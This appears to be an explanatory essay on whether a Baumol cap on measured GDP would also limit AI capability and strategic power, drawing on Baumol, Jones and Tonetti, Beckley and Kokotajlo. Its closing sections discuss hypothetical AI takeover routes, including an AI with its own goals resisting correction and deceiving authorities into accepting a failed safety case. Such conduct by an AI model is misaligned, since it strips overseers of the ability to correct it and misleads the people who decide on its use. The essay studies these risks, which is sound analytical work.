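# Whether a Baumol cap on measured GDP limits AI capability and strategic power

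## How GDP can grow slowly while one sector grows explosively

The Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease, is the tendency of industries with slow productivity growth to take a growing share of spending, which pulls the whole economy's growth toward their pace. The economist William Baumol developed the idea in the 1960s, at first with William Bowen in a study of the performing arts. It explained why concerts, schools and city services kept getting more expensive while factory goods got cheaper.

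Economists now apply the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). AI may make some kinds of work far more productive and leave others roughly as they are. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, could then keep growing by only a few percent a year, because the work AI had not sped up would hold it down. This limit on measured GDP is called the Baumol cap.

AI could still change the world quickly even if GDP growth were capped. Computing power, AI research, manufacturing and military strength bear more directly than GDP on who holds power and how dangerous AI becomes, and a cap on GDP may or may not limit them. They can grow faster than GDP because slow-growing sectors can come to dominate it.

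### Baumol's mechanism

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) sorts economic activities by the role labour plays in them. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can cut the hours year after year. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product. A half-hour performance by a horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and critics and audiences would object if the players used less. Baumol granted that the difference is one of degree. Broadcasting and recording, for instance, had already produced close substitutes for live performance.

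Baumol's model has two sectors and one input, labour. Output per hour is constant in the stagnant sector and grows at a constant rate r in the progressive sector. Workers can move between sectors, so wages in the two rise together, and Baumol assumed they also rise at r. Productivity growth offsets the higher wages in the progressive sector, so the cost of a unit stays flat there, while in the stagnant sector it rises without limit.

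What happens next depends on how buyers spend their money. If they keep spending the same share of it on each good, they buy relatively less and less of the stagnant good, which may survive only as a luxury, as Baumol thought had happened to hand-made furniture and stately homes. If they want the two goods in a fixed ratio, workers have to keep moving into the stagnant sector to maintain that ratio. Total output then grows at the rate r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), where t is time and K is a constant that depends on the ratio. The denominator keeps growing, so the growth rate falls toward zero.

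The cap therefore depends on demand as well as technology. Economists measure how demand responds to relative prices with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities people buy when the ratio of the prices changes by 1%. If it is below 1, people buy more of a good that gets cheaper, but not enough to offset the lower price, so its share of spending falls. If it is above 1, the share rises and the fast sector eventually dominates the economy. An invention that gives people an acceptable replacement for a slow service can raise the elasticity from below 1 to above 1.

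### What real GDP counts

GDP is the market value of the goods, services and structures that a country's economy produces in a given period. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American figures, counts only production for final use, so a baker's flour, an intermediate input, enters GDP once, as part of the price of the bread. Some output has no market price. According to the *NIPA Handbook*, BEA's guide to the national accounts, the agency values free government services at what they cost to produce, and goods that a firm makes for its own use either at cost or at the price of similar products.

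Real GDP is GDP corrected for price changes, which requires weighting each good. BEA's *Estimating Methods* gives an example. In one year people buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents; in the next, they buy 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents. Fruit output rises 20% at the first year's prices and 6% at the second year's. BEA takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, called a Fisher index, and gets growth of 12.7%. It then chains these yearly changes by multiplying them together.

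Under this method each good counts roughly in proportion to its share of current spending. For small changes the relation is an identity:

growth of real GDP = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + s₃g₃ + …

Here, s is a good's share of spending and g is the growth rate of its quantity. BEA seldom observes quantities directly, so for most goods it estimates them by dividing spending by a price index, the deflator, which should adjust for changes in quality. If the deflator doesn't account for an improvement in quality, measured g is too low.

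A Baumol cap is possible because a good's price can fall so sharply that its share of spending shrinks even as its quantity multiplies. If the share shrinks fast enough, each further doubling of quantity adds less to GDP than the one before.

### Two goods over ten years

Suppose an economy makes two goods using only labour, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Productivity doubles every year for the fast good and stays constant for the slow one. The fast good starts with 10% of spending and 10% of workers.

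The fast good's price halves each year relative to the slow good's. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio of spending on the fast good to spending on the slow good therefore falls by a factor of the square root of 2 each year. The ratio starts at 1 to 9, so after t years it is 1 to 9 × 2^(t/2). Because labour is the only cost and workers are free to move, they divide between the sectors in the same ratio as spending. If real GDP starts at 1, after t years it is 1/(0.9 + 0.1 × 2^(−t/2))².

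| Year | Share of spending and workers in the fast sector | Output of the fast good (start = 1) | Growth of real GDP in that year | Real GDP (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 7.3% | 1.5 | 6.1% | 106.1 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 2.1 | 4.4% | 110.8 |
| 5 | 1.9% | 6.2 | 1.6% | 118.7 |
| 10 | 0.35% | 35 | 0.3% | 122.6 |

Real GDP never rises more than about 23% above its starting level, however long the doubling continues. Yet the output of the fast good rises 35-fold in ten years and is still growing by more than 40% a year at that point. These results depend heavily on the elasticity. If it were 1, the fast good would keep its 10% of spending and GDP would grow about 7% every year. If it were 2, the fast good would take 99% of spending by the tenth year and GDP would be close to doubling annually.

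By year ten, productivity in the fast sector has risen 1,024-fold, but output has risen only 35-fold because nearly all the workers have left. They left because consumers have so much of the fast good that they would rather pay for more of the slow one.

Workers left the fast sector because of consumer demand, not because the technology required it. Suppose a government instead keeps 10% of the workforce there, whatever consumers want. Output of the fast good then rises the full 1,024-fold, while output of the slow good stays where it was. The combined value of the two goods to consumers rises by at most 11%, against 23% when labour can move. By the tenth year, consumption is about 9% lower than it would have been without the policy, but output of the fast good is 29 times as high. That would be a foolish trade if the fast good were a film library, but a government might accept it for computing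 power or drones. Governments at war have moved far larger shares of their workforce than this.

The example makes the generous assumption that the fast sector needs only labour and buys nothing from the slow one. If each chip required a fixed amount of some slow service, that service would be a bottleneck within the fast sector, and no government could remove it by moving workers.

It is also unclear how much GDP would grow under such a policy. At the prices consumers would be willing to pay, it would rise 11%. If statisticians valued the government's purchases at cost and had a correct deflator, a tenth of spending would go to a good whose quantity doubled every year, and GDP would double in the decade. If they deflated the spending by a wage index, they would record no growth. At the prices of the starting year, total output would be 103 times as large. BEA gave up fixed-year prices in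 1996, partly because they overstate growth in the years after the base year. That was sensible for an agency that tracks the economy from year to year, but it means the cap results partly from how the index is calculated and not only from the economy.

The slow good can also be a new product. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, imagines that AI fully automates production of everything people now buy and also makes a new good possible. At first, productivity in both the old and new goods grows 30% a year, and all the extra capacity goes into the new good because people value it more than additional units of the old one. Then productivity in the old good starts to double every year while productivity in the new good stalls. The old good now accounts for only 1/67 of spending, so GDP grows 1.5% a year, compared with 2% before the breakthrough.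 Without the new good, GDP would be doubling every year, even though the new good has only made people better off.

Jess Riedel objected in a reply that this is still Baumol's effect, since the same slowdown appears if both goods are available from the start. Riedel seems right about the arithmetic, but the example shows that a cap would still be possible even if today's economy were fully automated. Trammell thinks it much more likely than not that advanced enough AI would eventually push world growth above 10% a year, and denies only that economic theory guarantees it.

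### How much growth slow GDP can conceal

The identity also limits how large an explosively growing sector can be while GDP grows slowly. Suppose a sector sells final goods, its output doubles every year, statisticians measure that output correctly, and no other sector shrinks. If GDP grows 3%, the sector can account for at most 3% of spending when the opening year's prices supply the weights, or about 4% under Fisher's method. If everything else grows 2%, the limit falls to little more than 1%.

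So a sector's explosive growth can be missing from GDP only if the sector is a small share of spending, its output is mismeasured, its output is an intermediate input, or decline elsewhere offsets the growth. Even a small share can be a lot of money, since three percent of American GDP is about $900 billion a year, roughly what the country spends on its armed forces.

In 2024 and 2025, American AI output grew explosively while GDP growth stayed moderate. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimated from electricity use, chip characteristics and rental prices that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% in each of those years, and physical computing output by more than 210%. They then adjusted for quality. The price of having a model process a given amount of text, at a fixed level of performance, fell about 97% a year. Korinek and McKelvey put the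 effective fall at 94% because models were also giving longer answers, which means a dollar bought about 16 times as much as it had a year earlier. After this adjustment and a smaller one for the training of new models, they estimated that total AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year.

Korinek and McKelvey put the value that AI added in 2025 at about $250 billion, a little under 1% of the US economy. That share is small, but not small enough to explain why AI's growth doesn't show up in GDP statistics. If a sector growing that fast sold final goods and were measured correctly, it could account for only about a quarter of 1% of spending without pushing GDP growth above 3%. Korinek and McKelvey give two further reasons. Most AI output is an intermediate input, and official deflators record nothing close to a 94% fall in prices; declines of 20 to 30% a year already count as outliers. If all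 the improvement they measured had passed straight into final goods, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025.

They call those figures an upper bound, and the true values are probably well below it. The quality adjustment assumes that AI's value to the buyer rises in proportion to its benchmark score, and they do not claim that mismeasurement is yet large enough to shift the headline numbers much. A law firm that buys sixteen times as much AI for the same money adds to real GDP only if it produces more or better legal services, which it may not do if its lawyers still have to attend the same hearings.

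Data centres, the chips in them and software all count as investment, which is final spending rather than an intermediate input. BEA has also counted research and development as investment since 2013. But a model that a company develops for its own use is valued at cost, so GDP can miss gains in its capability. Suppose that a company spends $1 billion developing such a model, and the next year spends $1 billion on one that is ten times as capable. The two add the same amount to GDP before adjustment for prices, and only a deflator that captured the gain in capability would show any difference between them. This may be the most awkward case for anyone trying to judge power from GDP, since a laboratory's strongest model could be one that it never sells.

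### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Much of the argument about GDP and AI concerns takeoff, the period in which AI's effects go from modest to overwhelming. People disagree about how fast it will be, and they do not all measure the same thing. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom meant the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looks mainly at an earlier period, when AI is still below human level but already has a huge impact. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, by the report's author, Tom Davidson, defines the measure as the time AI takes to go from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2022. This measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

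The researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by gross world product (GWP), which is GDP summed over all countries. Kokotajlo reports in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that Christiano calls a takeoff slow if GWP doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In the two-good economy above, GDP never doubles if workers can move freely. If the government keeps workers in the fast sector, and statisticians value the government's purchases at cost with a correct deflator, GDP doubles, but only over about a decade. Neither case counts as a slow or fast takeoff by Christiano's test, although output of the fast good rises a thousandfold in the second.

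A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The holder might be a state, a company or an AI system. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as enough depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy. The definition doesn't mention GDP, and whether a country could gain such an advantage while its GDP grew 3% a year depends on weapons, industry and rivals.

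There are four positions on how GDP growth relates to AI's power. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", in producing ideas as well as goods. If the same reasoning applies to research and weapons, bottlenecks would limit power as well as GDP. Kokotajlo holds that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, could come years before GDP accelerates. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect AI-driven research to lead to an explosive expansion of industry. On this view, automated mines, factories and power plants could supply one another and grow without the slow sectors. The fourth position treats GDP as still the best available measure, and takes its definitions from Christiano and from Ajeya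 Cotra, who described transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast.

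## The view that bottlenecks limit power as well as GDP

On the most sceptical of the four positions, whatever limits GDP will also limit power. Research, industry and armed force all depend partly on work that machines do badly, so AI should speed them up little more than it speeds up the economy. Part of this argument comes from growth economists, who explain how a few slow tasks can hold back everything that depends on them. Another part comes from scholars of international relations, who argue that a country's power depends on the size and efficiency of its whole economy.

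The economic part of this view starts from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's idea to the tasks that make up production. As AI takes over more tasks, the ones people still do become the bottleneck. Likewise, in research, if AI does nine of the ten steps in making a discovery and a person has to do the tenth, the pace of discovery comes to depend on the tenth. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, uses this argument to claim that automating most tasks has very different effects from automating all of them. It also cites Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found in American data that uneven innovation across sectors had slowed overall productivity growth.

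Aghion, Jones and Jones accept that growth could explode if AI automated every task in producing both goods and ideas, but they leave open how long it might take to automate the last tasks.

### A model of weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to answer that with a model fitted to American data since 1950. Charles Jones is also one of the three authors of the earlier work. In the model, output requires a fixed set of tasks, all of them essential:

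Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here, Y is output, Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes the inner exponent negative. A task done in infinite quantity then adds zero to the sum, so output still depends on all the other tasks, which are the weak links.

Either a machine or a worker can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In the model that is one task with a series of new procedures. At the moment a firm switches from a worker to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better and the worker mostly doesn't. Productivity growth is therefore

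baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

where the baseline covers people's own improvement and any general gains. Two forces act on capital's share. Better machines make the tasks they do cheaper, which shrinks the share, just as Baumol's progressive sector shrinks as a share of spending. Automating more tasks raises it again. Growth has stayed steady because the two have roughly offset each other.

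This argument relies heavily on a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti note that published estimates are nearly always below 1, with a mean of 0.3 in one survey of the literature. They treat such estimates as an upper bound because the estimates also reflect firms moving tasks from people to machines. The share of income paid to computers has fallen since 2000, which also suggests a low elasticity.

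### Freezing automation in 1950

Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew 1.2% a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, while baseline growth was about zero. They then suppose that machines had improved just as quickly but had taken over none of the tasks people still did in 1950.

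About a third of tasks were automated at that point. In the counterfactual, those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, whereas it actually reached 42%. At least 87% of the productivity growth disappears. The January 2026 version of the paper reported that essentially all of it would disappear, with a central estimate of 134%. The loss could exceed 100% because estimated baseline growth was negative. The estimates differ mostly because Jones and Tonetti have since lowered the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss is 57%.

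If machines had only done a fixed list of jobs, seventy years of rapid improvement in them would have achieved very little. The same should apply to AI if it becomes extremely good at only a fixed list of tasks, which supports the view that bottlenecks limit power as well as GDP.

### Why infinite software adds only 2%

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if software became infinitely productive overnight. Let s be the share of costs that goes on the tasks software does, and suppose the amount of every other task stays the same. Dividing the production formula by its starting value gives

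(new output / old output)^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) + s × (growth in software tasks)^((σ−1)/σ)

The exponent is negative, so the last term vanishes as software becomes infinite. What remains is

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, infinite software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) generalized this into a rule of thumb that infinite amounts of a task raise GDP by that task's share of GDP. The rule holds only when σ is close to 0.5. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti now prefer, infinite software adds less than 1%.

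They repeat the calculation for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. Making this work infinitely productive raises output by a little under a fifth if σ is 0.3, by half if σ is 0.5, and more than threefold if σ is 0.75. If σ were 1 or more, infinite productivity in any one task would make output infinite.

These numbers depend on the strong assumption that the elasticity stays the same from today's amount of software to an infinite amount, and nobody has data on that. The 2% also covers only what software does now. People with unlimited software would presumably use some of it to take over bookkeeping or chip design, which the model would count as automating further tasks.

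The calculation also holds the rest of the economy fixed, including the people whose work has become free. As in the two-good economy, the gain is larger if workers can move. If programmers and their equipment moved to other work, the 2% gain would become 4%. If everyone in cognitive work moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be nearly 50%, compared with less than 20% in Jones and Tonetti's calculation. These gains are still far from infinite, so their main point holds, but their headline figures are small partly because the calculation keeps the rest of the economy fixed.

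### The simulated futures

For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti add the production of ideas to their model. A constant share of output goes to research, and new ideas make machines much better and people slightly better. Each idea is harder to find than the last. Automation raises output, more output pays for more research, and research leads to more automation, a loop they call a flywheel. Research uses the same final good as consumption and investment, so weak links hold back research exactly as much as they hold back the economy.

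They run the model with two rates of machine improvement. In one, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth in income per person starts at 2% a year and reaches only about 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been if growth had stayed at 2%. In the January version, the gain was 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060.

In the other scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The May talk calls this "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Annual growth starts at 4.7%, rises to 7.3% by 2030 and reaches 13% by 2040, when income per person is about three times what it would have been on the old trend. In the March version of the paper, growth in the same scenario reached only 9.6% in 2040. The simulation begins in 2020, and American growth since then has not been close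 to 4.7% a year, so the dates are more useful for showing how quickly growth could build up than for forecasting when it will.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to a low rate set by how fast people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes, and in the fast scenario income becomes infinite before 2060. Yet in the slow scenario, the GDP paths for these two cases are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

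Between these extremes is a case in which the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero but never gets there. Whether growth explodes then depends on how strongly output feeds back into itself through ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this feedback Φ and approximate it as

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / initial growth of output

The automation rate is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. In the leading model of weak links, growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a constant rate if it is below 1. Φ is 0.95 at the private business automation rate of 1.7% a year, and 2.06 at the computer industry's rate of about 4%. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but only after a very long time. So the model predicts a long delay before rapid growth, and a permanent cap only if some essential tasks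 can never be automated.

### Whether the model automates tasks too slowly

Much therefore depends on whether the automation rate is nearer 2% or 4%. No statistical agency records this rate, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed tasks that had been essential since at least 1950 and that people could in principle do, then estimated how far each had been automated in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The automation rate has been fairly steady, with a slight slowdown since 2000, although in software it has risen to more than 4%.

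Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and their January draft described the reliance on ChatGPT as the weak link in their results. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would drop from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which would greatly weaken the freezing result.

The longer historical record gives people who hold this view better grounds for expecting a slow pace of change. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones noted that American income per person had grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them changed the growth rate for long. New technologies took decades to spread because firms had to redesign factories and reorganise work around them.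 Self-driving cars are a more recent example of this slow spread. Several completed a desert race held by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in 2005, more than 20 years ago.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a blog post about the January version, argues that the model contains almost nothing specific to AI. In the model, ideas improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas real firms have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where a solution would be most profitable. The model has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that makes AI better at AI research. It also has no digital workers. If companies could accumulate AI workers as they do other capital, and these workers could do the bottleneck tasks, the slow growth of human labour would matter much less. The post acknowledges that suggesting such changes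 is far easier than building a model that includes them.

The criticism seems strongest for cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 for private business as a whole and in 2017 for the computer and software industries, so they contain almost nothing about recent AI. In the May talk, Jones said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had done better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. An average over seven decades is a poor guide to how quickly AI will automate the remaining office tasks.

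Physical work is a better candidate for a lasting weak link. Walking and handling objects are easy for people but have proved hard for machines, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, built an example in which matching an hour of human physical work takes ten million times as much computing as matching an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows 22% a year, as Bara assumed, cognitive work becomes fully automatable after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. If it instead tripled every year, as Korinek and McKelvey estimated that American AI computing did in 2024 and 2025, the wait for physical work would be about 17 years. The gap could be larger than ten million, and physical work also requires dexterous robot hands, which more computing won't provide.

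If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, people would still do half of their 2023 tasks in the early 2060s. At 4% a year, that point would come by about 2040. Neither rate leads to full automation soon, so anyone who expects it by 2030 has to believe that the historical pattern has already ended.

### From output to power

On this view, bottlenecks also limit power because laboratories, factories and armies are chains of complementary tasks. Jones lists the Dutch company ASML's machines, which print the patterns on advanced chips, among the weak links of the modern economy, alongside the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. An AI company with brilliant chip designs still needs ASML's machines, and an air force with perfect targeting software still needs runways, mechanics, fuel and missiles.

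*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives a further reason to expect bottlenecks to limit power as well as GDP. When tasks are complements, the return to automating one of them depends on how well the others are done. Adding up the percentage of tasks that AI can do is then misleading, because the whole value of a job that is 90% automatable may depend on the other 10%. The paper is about jobs, but the same logic should apply to a shipyard or a brigade.

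Even if AI could remove the weak links inside an army, a state would still have to pay for that army. Britain, the United States and the German states together accounted for less than a tenth of world manufacturing in 1800 and more than half in 1900, and their incomes per head roughly tripled over the same period. They also became the leading military powers. Few, if any, modern great powers have lacked a large economy.

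The political scientist Michael Beckley makes the most careful version of this argument in *The power of nations* (2018). He argues that GDP and military spending overstate the strength of poor, populous countries because they don't subtract what a state must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. In his view, power depends on the resources left after that spending. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of Beckley's book on American power, describes the method as a balance sheet of assets and liabilities.

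Since historical data on those costs are patchy, Beckley approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* traces the idea to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who thought a country's strength could be found in some combination of the two. Suppose one country has a billion people producing $2,000 each and another has 100 million producing $20,000 each. Their GDPs are equal, but the second scores ten times as high on Beckley's index.

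Beckley found that the index predicted the outcomes of past wars better than gross measures did. InDepthNews' *the secret of greatness lies in net resources* gives the 1937–39 war between China and Japan as an example. China had far more people, a sizeable GDP and a big military, but Japan had more net resources because its industry was more than three times as productive and its production, welfare and security costs were lower.

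If this is right, a Baumol cap would seem to limit power directly. A country with 3% growth and a steady population would raise its score on the index by about 80% in a decade, which is useful but hardly enough to dominate rivals that are also growing.

However, the index would be the same whether the country spent that decade building cinemas or expanding its drone fleet a thousandfold. It worked in the past partly because rich economies tended to have what wins wars, such as steel, engines and trained people. That link could become unreliable if one industry grows explosively while GDP growth is capped. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, warns more generally that quantitative rankings of power can give false confidence.

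Beckley's reasoning also weakens the case for a simple link between GDP and power. On his account, power depends on the surplus a state can use once its people's needs are met. If automated factories could produce weapons with few workers to house, feed or police, that surplus might grow much faster than GDP. The historical evidence shows that a broad, efficient economy is a great advantage, but not that military capability has to grow at the same pace as the economy.

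### Weak links inside the strategic sectors

Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't establish that bottlenecks limit power as well as GDP. It has a single final good, which people can consume, invest or spend on research. Because the model has no separate research sector, weak links that slow production of this good slow research equally. The model would imply a limit on power only if chips, laboratories and weapons were all produced in the same way as haircuts and houses. Jones doesn't conclude that bottlenecks limit power, and thinks weak links may bring some of AI's risks forward even while they delay its benefits.

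As the two-good economy showed, one part of an economy can grow a thousandfold even if total GDP is capped. So the bottleneck view holds only if the strategic sectors have bottlenecks of their own that are as tight as those in the wider economy.

Jones and Tonetti's industry figures suggest that industries differ a great deal. Between 1987 and 2017, total factor productivity grew 12.8% a year in computers and electronics but only 1.7% in motor vehicles and in retail. Productivity in computers rose more than 40-fold over the 30 years. If automation had been frozen in 1987, the computer industry would have lost at least 20% of its productivity growth, and retail at least 50%. Computer makers also needed managers, salespeople and lorry drivers, but this didn't limit their productivity growth to the rate in other industries.

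The formula that gave the infinite-software result can also be applied to a single industry. Suppose AI makes some of an arms industry's tasks free, and σ is again 0.3.

| Share of costs that AI makes free | Output if the remaining tasks get no extra resources | Output if the industry spends its savings on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
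| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

The middle column reflects the bottleneck view's assumptions. Even with 99% of its costs gone, the industry makes only seven times as many weapons. The last column assumes that money can buy more of whatever is still scarce at the current price, and output rises much more. A whole economy can move its freed workers into the remaining tasks, but a single industry can also draw workers from the rest of the economy. If a government doubled the arms industry's budget, output in the last column would double.

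The bottleneck view is persuasive about power to the extent that AI research, chip-making and weapons production are limited by bottlenecks that money can't quickly relieve, rather than by work that is merely slow. Money can mostly relieve a shortage of mechanics and welders, since a determined government can train more of them and pay them to leave other jobs. A shortage of ASML's machines looks harder to fix, at least for some years, because only ASML makes the most advanced ones and it depends on specialised suppliers of its own. A six-month experiment may be another such bottleneck if its results decide what to try next.

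## The view that the decisive events can come before GDP accelerates

AI could run into every one of these bottlenecks and still do its worst damage early, because taking control of a government may require far fewer machines than transforming an economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, made the best-known case for this in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020). He argued that faster economic growth and the loss of human control over AI are both effects of better AI, and that either could come first. He expected the loss of control to come first, but his main claim was the weaker one that GDP is only loosely connected to what people worried about AI want to know.

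### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should try to date the point of no return rather than the day AI takes control. He gives three examples of how people could lose the ability to reduce the risk while still running every government. In the first, a company has safely confined a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how to align it, meaning give it the goals its makers intend. Rivals are about to build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to. In the second, weaker AI systems make so much money that slowing AI development becomes politically impossible. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

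One reader objected that a point of no return exists only relative to some means of intervening. The strength of a net, for example, determines when it becomes too late to catch a falling ball. Kokotajlo agreed, and said he had meant a loss relative to the influence particular people have now.

The objection matters more than his reply suggests, because a few safety researchers could lose their influence over an AI company years before the American government lost its power to shut that company down. Paul Christiano told Kokotajlo that if the point of no return depends on what people could do with unprecedented political will, he would expect annual growth to exceed 100% before then. So part of their disagreement about timing is about whose influence counts.

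### Two effects of better AI

Kokotajlo reasons that little besides AI could make the world economy grow much faster in the next twenty years, say at 9% a year or more, so an acceleration would follow advances in AI. A point of no return caused by AI would also follow advances in AI, but perhaps different ones, and after a different delay.

Suppose the capabilities that speed up growth arrive in year G and take g years to affect GDP, while those that lead to a point of no return arrive in year P and take p years to do so. The point of no return comes first if

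P + p < G + g

Dangerous capabilities can therefore arrive after economically transformative ones and still take effect first. If AI that could transform the economy arrived in 2030 and took eight years to spread, growth would accelerate in 2038. If dangerous AI arrived in 2034 and needed only a year to take effect, the point of no return would come in 2035.

There is good reason to think g is large, since earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to spread. Such technologies can even reduce output at first, as Matthew Barnett noted in a comment on the essay, citing the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. The size of p is much less clear, since no AI has ever caused a point of no return.

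Kokotajlo also considered the objection that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so growth should accelerate somewhat before any catastrophe. He replied that growth would accelerate only once AI had automated an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then AI might well be able to cause at least one point of no return. The 30% is a guess, but Jones and Tonetti's estimates give his argument some support, since decades of steady automation brought no lasting rise in growth.

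Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the decisive events and the acceleration in GDP will happen at about the same time. That seems fair, but Christiano's argument only requires growth to accelerate first. Uncertainty about the delays is no more evidence against that order than against Kokotajlo's.

### Routes to an early point of no return

The essay lists nine ways a point of no return could come early, including "unknown unknowns". One is a sudden jump from AI that can do nothing important to AI that can do everything well and cheaply. Growth would then accelerate shortly after control was lost. Another is the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Kokotajlo pointed out that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could speed up world growth.

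AI might enable a political or military takeover before it accelerates GDP. The skills needed to win at politics or war might be easier for AI to learn than those needed to run an economy, and they might take effect sooner. Speeding up the economy means designing and testing new products, building factories and displacing established firms, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo later added a suggestion from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that regulation might keep AI from transforming the economy until AI was powerful enough to get around the regulators.

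AI could also affect politics before it has much effect on GDP, because new capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Kokotajlo imagined one that cost a million dollars a day to run and was the power behind a political faction. Running a thousand copies around the clock would cost $365 billion a year, more than 1% of American GDP, and they would work about as many hours as 4,400 full-time employees. Even if they all worked as well as the best human experts, they could replace very little of a workforce of more than 160 million. But a single copy advising a presidential candidate might affect who wins.

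This expensive period would probably be short. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, a system that cost $10,000 an hour would cost about $60 an hour two years later. Firms would then need more time to put it to use, so a political faction might have a head start of several years.

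The cost argument shows why AI's political effects could come before its economic ones, but it gives little reason to think the political effects would be decisive. Governments often ignore brilliant advisers, and a faction's rivals might have an AI of their own.

An AI with its own goals might only need to stop people from correcting it while its position improved, rather than seize power. In 2020, Kokotajlo expected its opponents to be a very small group of researchers and bloggers. If the method used to make the AI safe had failed, the AI would only have to convince the authorities that it had worked, and many respected people would already be saying so. The same thing could happen without any scheming by the AI if a company that dismissed the risks used its systems to win the argument.

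This route is probably the easiest to believe because it requires the least from the AI. It also depends the most on a loose definition of the point of no return. If a government accepts a bad safety case in March and changes its mind in June, it had not passed a point of no return in March.

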